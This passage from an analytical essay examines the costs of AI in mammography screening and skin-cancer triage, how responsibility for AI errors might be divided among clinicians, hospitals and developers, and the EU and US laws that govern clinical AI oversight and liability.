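| UK | AI alone | −£160 | 0.00009 |
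| UK | Two readers plus AI | +£73 | 0.00023 |
| Singapore | One reader plus AI | −S$32 | 0.0016 |
| Singapore | AI alone | +S$135 | 0.0072 |
| United States | Ordinary reading plus AI | +$936 | 0.0031 |

The Swedish model predicts no saving on reading itself. The AI removes about 0.7 readings per examination, which saves €1.89 at €2.70 per reading, but the licence costs €1.90. The predicted saving comes from finding cancers earlier, when treatment is cheaper.

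That part is probably too optimistic. Lyth and colleagues assumed that every additional cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared between screenings, so AI roughly halves interval cancers in their model. In MASAI's final results, the interval cancer rate was only 12% lower, and the difference could be due to chance. The predicted health gain is about four days per woman in the Swedish model, but less than two hours in the British model for one reader plus AI. Swedish women attend more screenings, but that can't explain most of the difference.

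The British savings depend heavily on the price of a human reading. Hill and Roadevin put it at £25.11, compared with £5.91 for the AI, so replacing one reader with AI saves about £19 per examination. A conference abstract about the English programme, *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, uses £4.83 for a human reading, and at that price the same AI costs about £1 more than the reader it replaces.

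The higher price of £25.11 per reading looks implausible. Hill and Roadevin use an average radiologist salary of £113,962, or roughly £69 an hour for 1,650 hours a year. At that rate, £25.11 pays for about 22 minutes, but a reading in PRAIM took 39 seconds on average. Overheads, temporary staff and third readings account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it. If a reading costs £4.83, replacing both readers would save only about £4 per examination instead of £44.

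In Singapore, reading a scan cost least with AI alone, at S$80, compared with S$97.50 for one radiologist plus AI and S$110 for two radiologists. But AI alone made the programme the most expensive overall, because follow-up tests after false alarms used up the saving, as they did in eye screening. In a simulated group of 10,000 women, AI alone produced 4,097 false alarms, compared with 1,761 for two radiologists and 1,225 for one radiologist plus AI.

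AI alone also missed fewer cancers, 85 compared with 144 for two radiologists. Goh and colleagues call the radiologist and AI together the most cost-effective choice, but AI alone seems better by their own threshold of S$50,000 per QALY. Moving from the combination to AI alone costs about S$30,000 for each additional QALY. A hospital that wanted to save money would keep the radiologist because the combination costs less, but a health ministry willing to pay S$50,000 per QALY might choose AI alone.

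The American result is easier to explain because the AI did not replace any human reading. It reduced false alarms but also found 21% more non-invasive cancers, which are expensive to treat even though many would never have caused harm. Each QALY cost $303,279. In Aberdeen, where the AI also worked as an additional reader, de Vries and colleagues found that the workload rose by 6% and recalls by 11.3%.

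Lyth and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which nobody reads the low-risk examinations and one radiologist reads the others. Compared with their main arrangement, it saves about €30 more per woman in screening costs but cuts the health gain from 10.8 to 5.2 QALYs per 1,000 women. The programme would save roughly €5,300 for each QALY it gave up, which is not worthwhile if a QALY is worth anything near the €50,000 they use as a threshold. The result depends on their assumption that this arrangement finds 9% fewer cancers than two readers with AI, so better software could change it.

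### Skin cancer and primary care

DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyses close-up photographs of skin lesions that family doctors have urgently referred as possible cancers. If it classifies a lesion as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist's review. The price is £30 per referral, plus £17 if one of the company's dermatologists checks the case, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by NICE, the body that assesses whether treatments and devices are good value for the National Health Service (NHS).

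At two NHS trusts, these second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharge decisions. NICE's assessors estimated that a review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. About 6% of urgent referrals are cancer, or 60 in every 1,000 patients. DERM alone would miss three of those 60 cancers, and a review would catch about two of the three.

The company's economic model assumes that DERM correctly clears 42% of the patients without cancer. At that rate, reviewers would have to check almost 400 cases, at a cost of about £6,800, and would send 160 to 200 patients back to a dermatologist. Each cancer they caught would require about £3,800 of reviews and around 100 further dermatology assessments. That may be justified for a melanoma, but is harder to justify for a basal cell carcinoma, which usually grows slowly and rarely spreads.

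NICE couldn't tell whether DERM saves money compared with dermatologists who assess photographs without AI. It allowed NHS services to use DERM for three years while the company collects evidence, with a professional reviewing cases of patients with black or brown skin. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* tells hospitals to record how much dermatology time and other resources they use before and after introducing the technology. These records should eventually provide better evidence than the models do.

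The company, Skin Analytics, is more confident about savings. Its *NICE Resource Impact Tool* reports that, under the default assumptions in NICE's calculator, using DERM across England could save 115,000 dermatologist hours and £24 million a year compared with assessing photographs without AI. These figures are for autonomous use, so checking every discharge would reduce the savings considerably.

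Less is known about costs in primary care, but the Kenyan trial of AI Consult allows a rough calculation. The tool apparently didn't shorten consultations, so it could pay for itself only by preventing harm. If it prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, which is within the trial's estimated range, and each failure would have cost the patient and the clinic a total of $40, the tool would be worth 20 cents per visit.

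### Why saved time may not become saved money

The formula counts every saved minute as a saving of c, but a hospital doesn't pay a salaried radiologist less because she finishes early. The 44% fall in readings in MASAI would reduce spending on radiologists only if the hospital employed fewer of them, left a vacancy open or bought fewer readings from outside. If she saves three minutes on each of 20 cases, that hour may also be too scattered to be useful.

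Skin Analytics describes DERM's savings as "capacity-releasing", meaning that they free staff for other work. This can be very valuable where staff are scarce. Hill and Roadevin cite a 29% shortage of consultant radiologists in the UK, so saving an hour of a radiologist's time may shorten another patient's wait. But a manager can't use the same hour both to cut the budget and to see patients on the waiting list.

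New work can also take up the time saved. NICE's clinical experts worried that many patients would move from the urgent dermatology queue to the routine one, where someone would still have to diagnose their rash. Gupta writes in Hindustan Times that AI may also find more abnormalities and so prompt more follow-up.

#### Khullar's argument about demand

The physician Dhruv Khullar argues that AI could increase the number of clinicians in the long run. Weill Cornell Medicine's *How Will AI Impact the Future of the Clinical Workforce?* summarises his article, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2026. He accepts that AI may replace some healthcare jobs but gives three reasons to expect overall growth.

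The first is the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something once it becomes more efficient. Cataract surgery and joint replacement became safer and took clinicians less effort, and many more patients had them. In the invented example, reviewing a quarter of cases cuts the cost per case from $30 to $12. If the lower cost led to more than two and a half times as many cases, total spending would rise. Khullar thinks this is especially likely if developers price AI close to what they pay to run it.

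He also rejects the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. AI may make new treatments possible, and these could require new kinds of specialists.

His third reason comes from O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a chain of steps, one failure can ruin the result, so improving any one step is worth more when the others are reliable. Suppose care has five steps and each goes right 90% of the time. Improving the clinician's step to 95% raises the chance that all five go right by 3.3 percentage points. If AI has already brought the other four steps to 99%, the same improvement adds 4.8 points. Automating some tasks can therefore make the remaining human ones more valuable.

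The argument is plausible for care that still needs a clinician at some step, but weaker where AI can provide the whole service. Surgeons still had to perform each additional cataract operation, whereas software that renews prescriptions by itself could handle ten times as many renewals without ten times as many physicians. Higher spending also isn't necessarily a failure, since it can pay for real benefits, such as restored sight after cataract surgery.

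#### Monitoring

Hill and Roadevin allow £2.02 per examination for the AI licence and £3.89 for computing, governance and staff time, so running and overseeing the software costs almost twice as much as licensing it. The £3.89 comes from a pilot, and a large programme might pay less per examination.

Small clinics pay more per case for audits because an audit needs about the same number of cases at any site. If reviewing a case takes 8 minutes at $3 a minute, an audit of 200 cases a month costs $4,800. That is 48 cents per case for a hospital with 10,000 cases a month and $4.80 for a clinic with 1,000. Small clinics could reduce the cost by pooling their audits, provided they use the same version of the software on similar patients.

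#### Payment rules

In 2023, *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* estimated that wider use of AI could save 5% to 10% of American health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year. Whether patients and insurers receive any of these savings depends on how they pay for care.

Suppose an insurer pays a clinic $40 per case. Without AI, the clinic spends $30 and keeps $10. If it uses AI and reviews a quarter of cases, it spends $12 and keeps $28, but the insurer still pays $40. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) argues that efficiency lowers costs for those who pay for care only if insurers reduce what they pay providers.

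Reducing the fee can also discourage review. At $25 per case, the clinic that reviews a quarter of cases keeps $13, which is more than it earned before it had AI. A clinic that reviews every case for four minutes spends $18 per case and keeps $7. The insurer would be rewarding the first clinic for reviewing less without knowing whether its patients were as safe.

AI can also raise costs. Awesome Capital's *AI Scribes Boost Physician RVUs but Could Also Raise Healthcare Costs* (2026) reports on a study in *JAMA Network Open* and other analyses of AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. RVUs, or relative value units, measure a physician's work for payment in the United States. More RVUs could mean that physicians see more patients, or that fuller notes justify a higher charge for the same visit. Only the first gives patients more care. The Harvard economist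 Ben Sommers warns in Awesome Capital's *AI May Drive Health Costs Up, Doc-Economist Says* (2026) that an AI "arms race" in medicine may push costs up. For example, if hospitals bought AI to claim more from insurers and insurers bought AI to refuse more claims, both would pay for software without treating any more patients.

Payment can also be too low for a useful system to spread. The review of eye screening describes an analysis of private practices that would pay $25 for each AI screening and receive Medicare's fee. The analysis concluded that these terms did not encourage adoption. Paying only for cases signed by a physician would create a different problem, because a clinic could collect the full fee for a two-second signature.

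### Who receives the savings and who bears the risk

The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, but these go to different parties. The hospital usually keeps the value of the saved time, the developer receives most of the AI's price, and the patient suffers most of the harm from an added error.

Suppose reviewing only a quarter of cases adds five harmful errors per 10,000, each causing a loss of $50,000. The added loss averages $25 per case, which turns the $18 saving into a net loss of $7. But if the hospital pays only a tenth of the loss, through compensation and further treatment, its share is $2.50 per case and it still saves $15.50. The hospital could therefore introduce the arrangement in good faith, with accurate accounts, and leave people worse off overall.

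A decision that harms some patients may help others. According to Skin Analytics, dermatologists find more than a third of melanomas in patients on routine pathways, who wait longer than urgent patients. If DERM frees dermatologists to see routine patients sooner, it could save lives even if it occasionally discharges someone with cancer. Routine patients don't benefit if the hospital leaves dermatology posts empty instead. Clinicians can also be worse off if managers remove the easy cases from their lists and expect them to handle the difficult ones at the same speed as before.

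A hospital could spend part of the saving to reduce the risk. In the invented example, it could review 37.5% of cases instead of 25%, which would add an average of one minute, or $3, per case. It would still save $15 per case, more than if it did a four-minute check of every case. If each harmful error costs $50,000, the additional reviews would pay for themselves by preventing 0.6 harmful errors per 10,000 cases.

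## Assigning duties among clinicians, hospitals and developers

A hospital, clinician or developer that must answer for the errors that lighter review lets through has more reason to prevent them. The division of duties therefore affects patients' safety as well as fairness between the parties. One could hold the clinician fully responsible, have clinicians and developers share responsibility, hold the hospital responsible because it chose and configured the system, or hold the developer responsible for whatever the AI does without a clinician.

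### Full responsibility for the clinician

Smith and colleagues reject this position but give a good argument for it. Clinicians have long taken advice from colleagues and computers. The clinician in charge gathers this advice, checks it for mistakes and makes the final decision. Recognising bad advice is part of her job, so she is responsible if she acts on it. The patient also has one person who must explain the decision and can't refer him to a software company.

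Doctors' organisations also often place final responsibility on the doctor. The framework that the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published in August holds physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Medical Economics quotes a speaker on an AMA panel who said that physicians who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and who also wanted a law requiring developers to disclose exactly what their tools can and can't do. Such disclosure is important because a doctor can fairly be held responsible for a tool's advice only if she has some way to judge it.

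Smith and colleagues argue that a clinician often can't tell whether an AI system's output is correct, because she can't question an opaque system as she could a colleague. Her hospital bought the system because it supposedly notices things she can't, but the developer warns her that it is sometimes wrong. She is at fault if she follows a wrong output or overrides a correct one. She could protect herself only by no longer using the system, and then patients would lose its benefits.

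This reply doesn't excuse every error. Smith and colleagues describe a model, never used on patients, that predicted who would die of pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, because hospitals treat them so intensively that fewer of them die. A doctor who sent such a patient home on the model's advice should have known better, however opaque the model was. It seems fair to hold doctors fully responsible for errors that ordinary medical knowledge would expose, but not for missing a faint tumour that the software missed and a competent radiologist would probably have missed too.

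Researchers at the University of York warn that clinicians risk becoming liability sinks under the usual arrangement, in which the AI makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or rejects it. The clinician remains just as legally accountable, even though their role is reduced to a "sense check". The researchers add that this arrangement makes clinicians less able to respond to what each patient wants, which is what they do best. It also threatens the cost savings, since a doctor who expects to be blamed for every error has good reason to recheck everything.

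Smith and colleagues argue that a lawsuit can damage a clinician's career and private life even though the hospital usually pays for its employees' mistakes. The arrangement also gives developers no incentive to make their systems safer than profit requires. Software companies have no equivalent of the regulators who can remove a bad doctor from practice.

### When a clinician may rely on the system

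Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, discuss a doctor who misses a cancer because an imaging system failed to point it out. They propose judging her by the principle of confidence, which lets people in a shared activity assume, without constant checking, that the others will do their duty. A driver with a green light can expect the cross traffic to stop, and a surgeon can expect the anaesthetist to watch the patient's breathing. The assumption lapses when there is clear evidence that someone is failing, so a driver who sees a lorry running the red light must brake.

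A doctor could therefore normally rely on the AI without being at fault if it was wrong. But she would have a duty to contradict it in some cases, such as when the hospital was using it for a purpose outside its certification or when she had concrete and serious doubts about its reliability. Verdicchio and Perin hope this duty would discourage blind acceptance, while the general rule would spare doctors from having to prove they were right to trust the system.

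They acknowledge that some AI systems may not yet be reliable enough for such a rule. They also concede that a doctor may have to examine the output to notice that something is wrong with it, which would bring back the work the rule was supposed to save. A hospital could reduce this problem by specifying which warning signs a radiologist must look for, such as a lump the patient has reported, an obvious change since her last mammogram, or a recent notice about a software fault. Checking these takes less time than a full independent reading. It won't reveal every faint tumour, but under the principle, the radiologist wouldn't be blamed for missing one.

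A harder problem is that the principle was meant for people who owe duties to one another. The surgeon can reasonably trust the anaesthetist partly because the anaesthetist has trained for years and could lose her licence. Software has no duties, so a doctor who trusts it is trusting the people who built, tested and installed it. The principle can protect clinicians only if those people have duties too. Verdicchio and Perin want designers, manufacturers, distributors and users to have specific duties to assess and control risks.

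### Sharing responsibility with the developer

Smith and colleagues argue that a developer should accept a duty of care towards patients because it chose to sell software meant to influence clinical decisions about them. It can foresee that the software will sometimes produce a harmful output and that clinicians will sometimes accept one even when told to double-check everything, so that instruction doesn't remove the developer's responsibility.

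Smith and colleagues would have the parties agree on criteria before using the system, then apply them after each incident to decide each party's share of responsibility. Pooled insurance could help compensate the patient. They would hold the company collectively responsible for its model, because many people contribute to it and finding the one programmer whose work caused a bad recommendation would be nearly impossible.

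The obvious danger is the diffusion of responsibility that Bleher and Braun describe, in which each party waits for another to act. If a hospital and a developer share the job of testing updates, each may assume that the other has done it. They can avoid this by assigning each task to only one of them, while still sharing the cost of a bad outcome. An agreement that the developer will test each update on archived images and send the hospital the results is much more useful than one that makes both parties "responsible for safety".

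### The hospital's choices

The case for holding the hospital responsible is that an AI system's performance depends heavily on how people use it. I. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, makes this point in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) and says that results can differ greatly between hospital systems. The hospital usually decides which cases the software analyses, how much time clinicians have for review, and what happens after an alert. A radiologist can't change most of these things, and the developer may not know about them. In Aberdeen, an update to the mammography machines may have caused the software to flag more women, and the screening unit was best placed to know about the update.

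The framework in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* makes health systems accountable for careful purchasing, local testing, cybersecurity, training, and fitting the AI into clinical work. Cohen says that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI in the United States. The hospital may therefore be the only party besides the developer to examine a system before clinicians use it.

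But hospitals differ in what they can afford. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations that place most of the burden on individual facilities. Cohen and his colleagues consider them a good start but want them changed to reduce costs, especially for small hospital systems. Giving a hospital a duty it can't afford to carry out may give an injured patient someone to blame, but it doesn't prevent the injury. A small hospital could more realistically agree to use only systems that a larger hospital or an independent body has tested on similar patients.

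### The developer and autonomous AI

When the AI acts alone, no one can argue that a clinician made the final decision. The developer designed the model, knows the most about how it fails, and can correct it for every customer at once. The AMA takes a similar view of defective products in a policy it adopted on 9 November, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

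Verdicchio and Perin consider a sliding scale on which the doctor's responsibility falls and the developer's rises as automation increases. They are sceptical because so many people shape even a highly automated system that it's hard to say how autonomous it is. They also oppose full automation in medicine, arguing that patients have a right to an explanation and that a doctor can provide one only by taking part in every decision. This objection seems weaker for clearing low-risk mammograms, since the screening unit's director could give the explanation.

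However, the developer should not have to answer for everything the AI does alone. Suppose a developer states that its software will miss about two cancers in every 5,000 examinations it clears, and a screening programme accepts that rate. If the software misses two, it has performed as stated, and the programme should answer for having accepted the risk. If it misses six, the developer should answer if the cause is a flaw in the model, and the programme should answer if the cause is its use of the software on women with implants, against the instructions.

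The developer's duty is therefore best understood as delivering the performance it claimed under the conditions it specified. Those conditions must be ones that a hospital can meet. Otherwise, a developer could escape responsibility by requiring, for instance, that an experienced radiologist double-check every result of a product it sells as autonomous.

### The American Medical Association's test

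Each of these positions is right about some failures, so a test for deciding between them is useful. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the AMA's framework of 13 October bases accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm.

Authority, control, knowledge and the ability to prevent harm often belong to different parties. Authority is the right to make a decision, such as whether to install an update. Control is the practical power to change what happens. A radiologist whose contract lets her reject any AI output has authority, but she has little control if her worklist leaves her a few seconds per image. The developer may know that its software performs poorly on images from an older scanner, while only the hospital knows that it still has one. The ability to prevent harm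 includes having the money, staff and time to act on a warning.

The AMA's test resembles Smith and colleagues' two conditions for blaming someone, which are that the person could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Their version deals better with developers that are unaware of a risk. If knowing about a risk makes a developer accountable, one that never looks for problems could seem less accountable than one that does. Smith and colleagues avoid this by asking what a reasonable and diligent developer would have foreseen, and the AMA's test needs the same addition. The AMA's test also doesn't specify how to weigh its four factors when they point to different parties, so it can guide an agreement but can't be used to calculate anyone's share of the blame.

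The association followed this with an issue brief on liability on 29 October. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the brief as a more detailed account of who should answer for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI. The brief gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control. The York group makes essentially the same complaint about liability sinks.

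*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover certain losses of the other. If a hospital promises to cover a developer's losses from lawsuits, the hospital may have to pay for a flaw in the model, even if everyone agrees that the developer caused it. A hospital that wants a fair division of duties therefore has to read the contract as well as the safety documents.

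The AMA represents physicians and has an interest in moving liability to other parties, so developers and hospitals should have a say in the details. Its argument may still be right, especially since ethicists have reached a similar conclusion.

On 12 November, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists the priorities as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. The Federation's involvement is useful because state boards license and discipline doctors. But as Utah's licensing board discovered with Doctronic, a board may have little power over a software company. If boards tightened the rules for doctors while developers' duties stayed voluntary, doctors would be more likely to become liability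 sinks.

### An update that misses more cancers

Suppose a screening programme examines 4,000 women a month, of whom 24 have cancer. Software tags 2,000 of the examinations as normal, including one of the cancers, and a radiologist takes a quick look at each tagged examination. Radiologists notice about half of these cancers, so the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer in about one woman every two months.

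The developer then releases a new version. It is slightly better at ranking examinations from least to most suspicious, but it gives lower scores overall, and the hospital doesn't change its cut-off. The software now tags 2,320 examinations a month as normal, including four cancers. If radiologists still notice half of these cancers, they send two women a month home with an undetected cancer.

By the AMA's test, the developer had authority over the release and was best able to know that the scores had changed. The hospital had authority over the cut-off and could have tested the new version before using it. The radiologists controlled only their own response to each tag and may not have known that the version had changed. The table gives a reasonable division of duties.

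| Party | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Compare both versions on images with known outcomes, tell hospitals how the scores and missed cancers change, and recommend a new cut-off | Monitor results across all customers, warn every hospital when one finds a problem, and restore the old version on request |
| Hospital | Block automatic installation, test the new version on its own past cases, choose the cut-off and tell the radiologists what has changed | Monitor the share of examinations tagged as normal, record which version scored each one, stop using the version if necessary, and find and inform the affected women |
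| Radiologist | Learn which kinds of cases the change affects, and object if there is too little time to review them | Look for the agreed warning signs, override the tag when they contradict it, and report unusual results |

The framework in Becker's Hospital Review makes developers accountable for disclosing updates and requires new testing after any important one. It also calls for change logs and time-stamped records, because without them nobody can tell which version of the model produced a result.

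The test on old images is the most valuable step. If the hospital has images from 240 women with confirmed cancer, the old version would tag about 10 of the women as normal and the new version about 40. No radiologist could notice this difference from her own cases, but the test could reveal it in an afternoon, before the update affected any patient. A clinic that finds only 20 cancers a year would need 12 years to collect as many images, so it can't fairly bear this duty alone. The developer or a group of clinics would have to run the test for it.

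If nobody runs this test, the hospital can still notice the problem quickly by counting tags. The number of tagged examinations rises from 500 to 580 per 1,000, and chance alone would rarely change it by more than about 30. A random audit is much less sensitive. If a second radiologist rereads 200 of the month's tagged examinations, the chance that the sample includes either of the two missed cancers is only about one in six.

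Once the hospital finds the fault, it should look for the women already affected. After three months, the new version has tagged almost 7,000 examinations. The hospital could run the old version on these examinations and have radiologists carefully reread only those that the old version wouldn't have tagged. If the new version tags everything the old one did, that leaves 960 examinations to reread, which would take about 10 hours at PRAIM's average reading time. Most of the extra missed cancers should be among those 960.

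Responsibility for missing those cancers depends on what each party did. If the developer installed the update overnight without telling anyone, it had almost all the relevant knowledge and control, and should answer for most of the harm. If it had warned the hospital to change the cut-off and the hospital ignored the warning, the hospital should answer for most of it. If one of the women had reported a lump on her form and the radiologist confirmed the "normal" tag without reading it, the radiologist should share responsibility for that woman's missed cancer, but not for the others.

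### Telling clinicians who is responsible

How responsibility is divided might also change how carefully clinicians think. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* reports a randomised experiment that Tianya Liu and Ji Wu ran between December 2025 and January 2026 to test this. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each of four groups.

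The physicians diagnosed 10 written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, they first gave their own diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. They then saw a diagnosis and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses matched, they went on to the next case. If not, they could revise their diagnosis and rate their confidence again.

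One group received no special instructions about responsibility. A second read that physicians had full responsibility, and a third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. The second and third groups also saw prompts during the cases that reinforced the message. In the "dynamic" group, prompts about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) |
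|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Prompts at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Physicians who saw prompts when they disagreed with the AI were correct 12.5 percentage points more often than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The equal-responsibility group was correct 9.6 points less often than the control group, but that difference could be due to chance (the interval runs from 19.9 points worse to 0.7 better). Its confidence, however, matched its accuracy significantly less well than the control group's did. The groups' initial diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the differences arose after the physicians saw the AI's advice.

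Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made almost no difference, and Liu and Wu suggest that liability pressure may not be enough to overcome cognitive biases. The result is too imprecise to show this, because it is compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 10. Physicians in the control group also probably assumed that they were responsible for their own diagnoses, so the other group may have learned nothing new from the statement.

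The result for prompts at disagreement is more impressive, and would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing three groups with the control on two outcomes. But it is hard to explain without knowing how often GPT-5.2 was right, which the paper doesn't report. Physicians in both the equal-responsibility and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, yet the equal-responsibility group was less accurate than the control group and the dynamic group was more accurate. If the advice was mostly right, it's strange that following it more often didn't help the equal-responsibility group. If it was often wrong, the prompts may have helped physicians decide when to reject it, which would be an important finding.

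The prompts may also have worked simply by making physicians stop and think. To tell whether responsibility mattered, the experiment would have needed another group that saw a neutral message at the same moment, such as "Please check this case again."

The confidence figures are also hard to interpret. The paper defines the gap as the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy but doesn't make clear whether the researchers calculated it for each case or from averages. Suppose a physician gets seven of 10 cases right and is 80% confident every time. Her gap is 0.38 if calculated case by case and then averaged, but only 0.1 if calculated from her average confidence and accuracy. The dynamic group's gap of 0.040 is hardly possible case by case, because physicians would have had to be almost certain whenever they were right and have almost no confidence whenever they were wrong. The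 researchers therefore probably used averages. By that measure, the physician in the example would get a perfect score if she were 70% confident in every case, even though her confidence wouldn't help identify which diagnoses were wrong.

The physicians necessarily knew what the statements said about responsibility, because the statements were the treatment. Liu and Wu entered the study in a clinical trial registry only afterwards, but this is a minor concern because they had recorded its outcomes and planned analyses on another platform before collecting data. Every group ended up with exactly 24 physicians, which is odder because simple randomisation followed by nine exclusions would produce this by chance only about once in a thousand times. Perhaps the recruitment platform kept recruiting until each group was full.

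The experiment's most important limitation is that no patient could be harmed and no physician could be sued. It tested how physicians responded to reading about responsibility, and a real change in liability might affect them differently. For example, they might order more tests or refuse to use the AI. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians could tire of the prompts and start ignoring them.

A hospital could still try such prompts cheaply wherever clinicians record their own opinion before seeing the AI's. The prompts wouldn't have helped much with the faulty update, because a radiologist who glances at an examination tagged as normal will usually agree with the tag, and then no prompt appears.

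## What the law requires of clinicians and who is liable for harm

Hospitals and developers can divide their duties by contract, but a contract can't release them from the law. Some laws require a person to take part when AI contributes to medical decisions, and others determine who must compensate an injured patient. Few laws require clinicians to approve every output, but those who fear a lawsuit may check them all anyway.

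### Laws that require a human

The EU's AI Act classifies medical software as high-risk if it needs an independent assessment under the rules for medical devices, as most diagnostic software does. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and suspend use of a system if it appears dangerous.

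*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) takes the Act to mean that decision-support systems cannot work fully autonomously. That reading seems too strict. Article 14 requires people to confirm individual outputs only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. For a medical task like clearing low-risk mammograms, audits and the power to suspend the system might therefore be enough. But the paper is right that Article 14 gives little detail on how oversight should work in practice.

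Hospitals also have time to prepare. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In the United States, the main federal rule concerns how developers design software, not how doctors use it. A 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. According to *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion piece by an emergency physician who had joined an AI company, the update lets AI tools operate with less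 oversight when they assist doctors. Its example is software that warns a doctor about a dangerous drug interaction before she signs a prescription.

The doctor must be able to review the basis of the warning, but the exemption doesn't depend on whether she does. It doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so mammography systems count as medical devices even when a radiologist reads every image. Autonomous software doesn't qualify either, so developers of software that works from text have a reason to keep a doctor nominally involved.

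State laws vary more. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified health professional must make those decisions after considering the patient's history, circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. Insurers can still approve care automatically, so the law reserves human review for the decisions most likely to harm patients. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the AMA adopted a broader position in June 2026, opposing the use of autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of physician review in any coverage decision.

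Eight states passed laws in 2026 that limit insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage solely on the basis of AI, according to KFF. At least five restricted AI in mental health care, and California required health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. Congress could still override such laws, but KFF thinks a broad override may be less likely after the midterm elections. States can also relax their own rules, as Utah did for Doctronic.

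| Rule | Who must comply | Must a human approve every case? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers | No. People must be able to oversee the system and override its outputs. |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals and other users | No. Competent people must oversee the system. |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Developers who want the exemption | No. Clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation. |
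| California's law on medical necessity | Health insurers | Yes, before denying, delaying or changing care. No, before approving it. |
| California's law on clinical AI | Health facilities | Apparently not. Clinicians must retain independent judgement. |
| State laws on AI in mental health care | Providers of therapy | Generally, a licensed person must provide the therapy itself. |

### Negligence by clinicians

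An injured patient who sues a clinician usually has to prove negligence. She must show that the clinician owed her a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused her injury. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, describe the standard as what a conscientious average doctor would have done in the same situation. Following medical guidelines strengthens a doctor's defence but doesn't guarantee it will succeed.

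In the earlier example, a radiologist missed a woman's cancer after software tagged her mammogram as normal. The radiologist clearly owed the woman a duty of care. Whether the radiologist met the standard of care depends largely on what competent colleagues would have seen. She probably wasn't negligent if most of them would have missed the tumour too. But if the tumour was obvious, the software's tag would be a weak defence, and so would the fact that she spent only 16 seconds on the images.

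Causation is often harder to prove. Suppose an earlier diagnosis would have given the woman a 60% chance of survival and the delay reduced it to 50%. If she dies, the delay probably wasn't the cause, because 40 of every 100 women like her would have died anyway and the delay added 10 deaths. A court would award nothing if it required proof that the delay more likely than not caused her death. But Wei and colleagues note that France, Italy and many US states allow compensation for a lost chance of recovery. A court there might award a tenth of the full damages.

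The standard of care also changes with medical practice. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) cites surveys showing that roughly half of American physicians use OpenEvidence, a free AI tool that supports clinical decisions. If such tools become routine and are shown to prevent errors, a court could eventually find a doctor negligent for not using one.

### Hospital liability

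A hospital generally has to pay for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for instance by buying unsuitable software or failing to train staff. In some countries, patients can also sue it for breach of contract. Wei and colleagues explain that the law then typically presumes fault, so the hospital must prove it was diligent. Patients also tend to have longer to sue. In Italy they have ten years for a contract claim and five for a negligence claim, which matters when a cancer takes years to appear.

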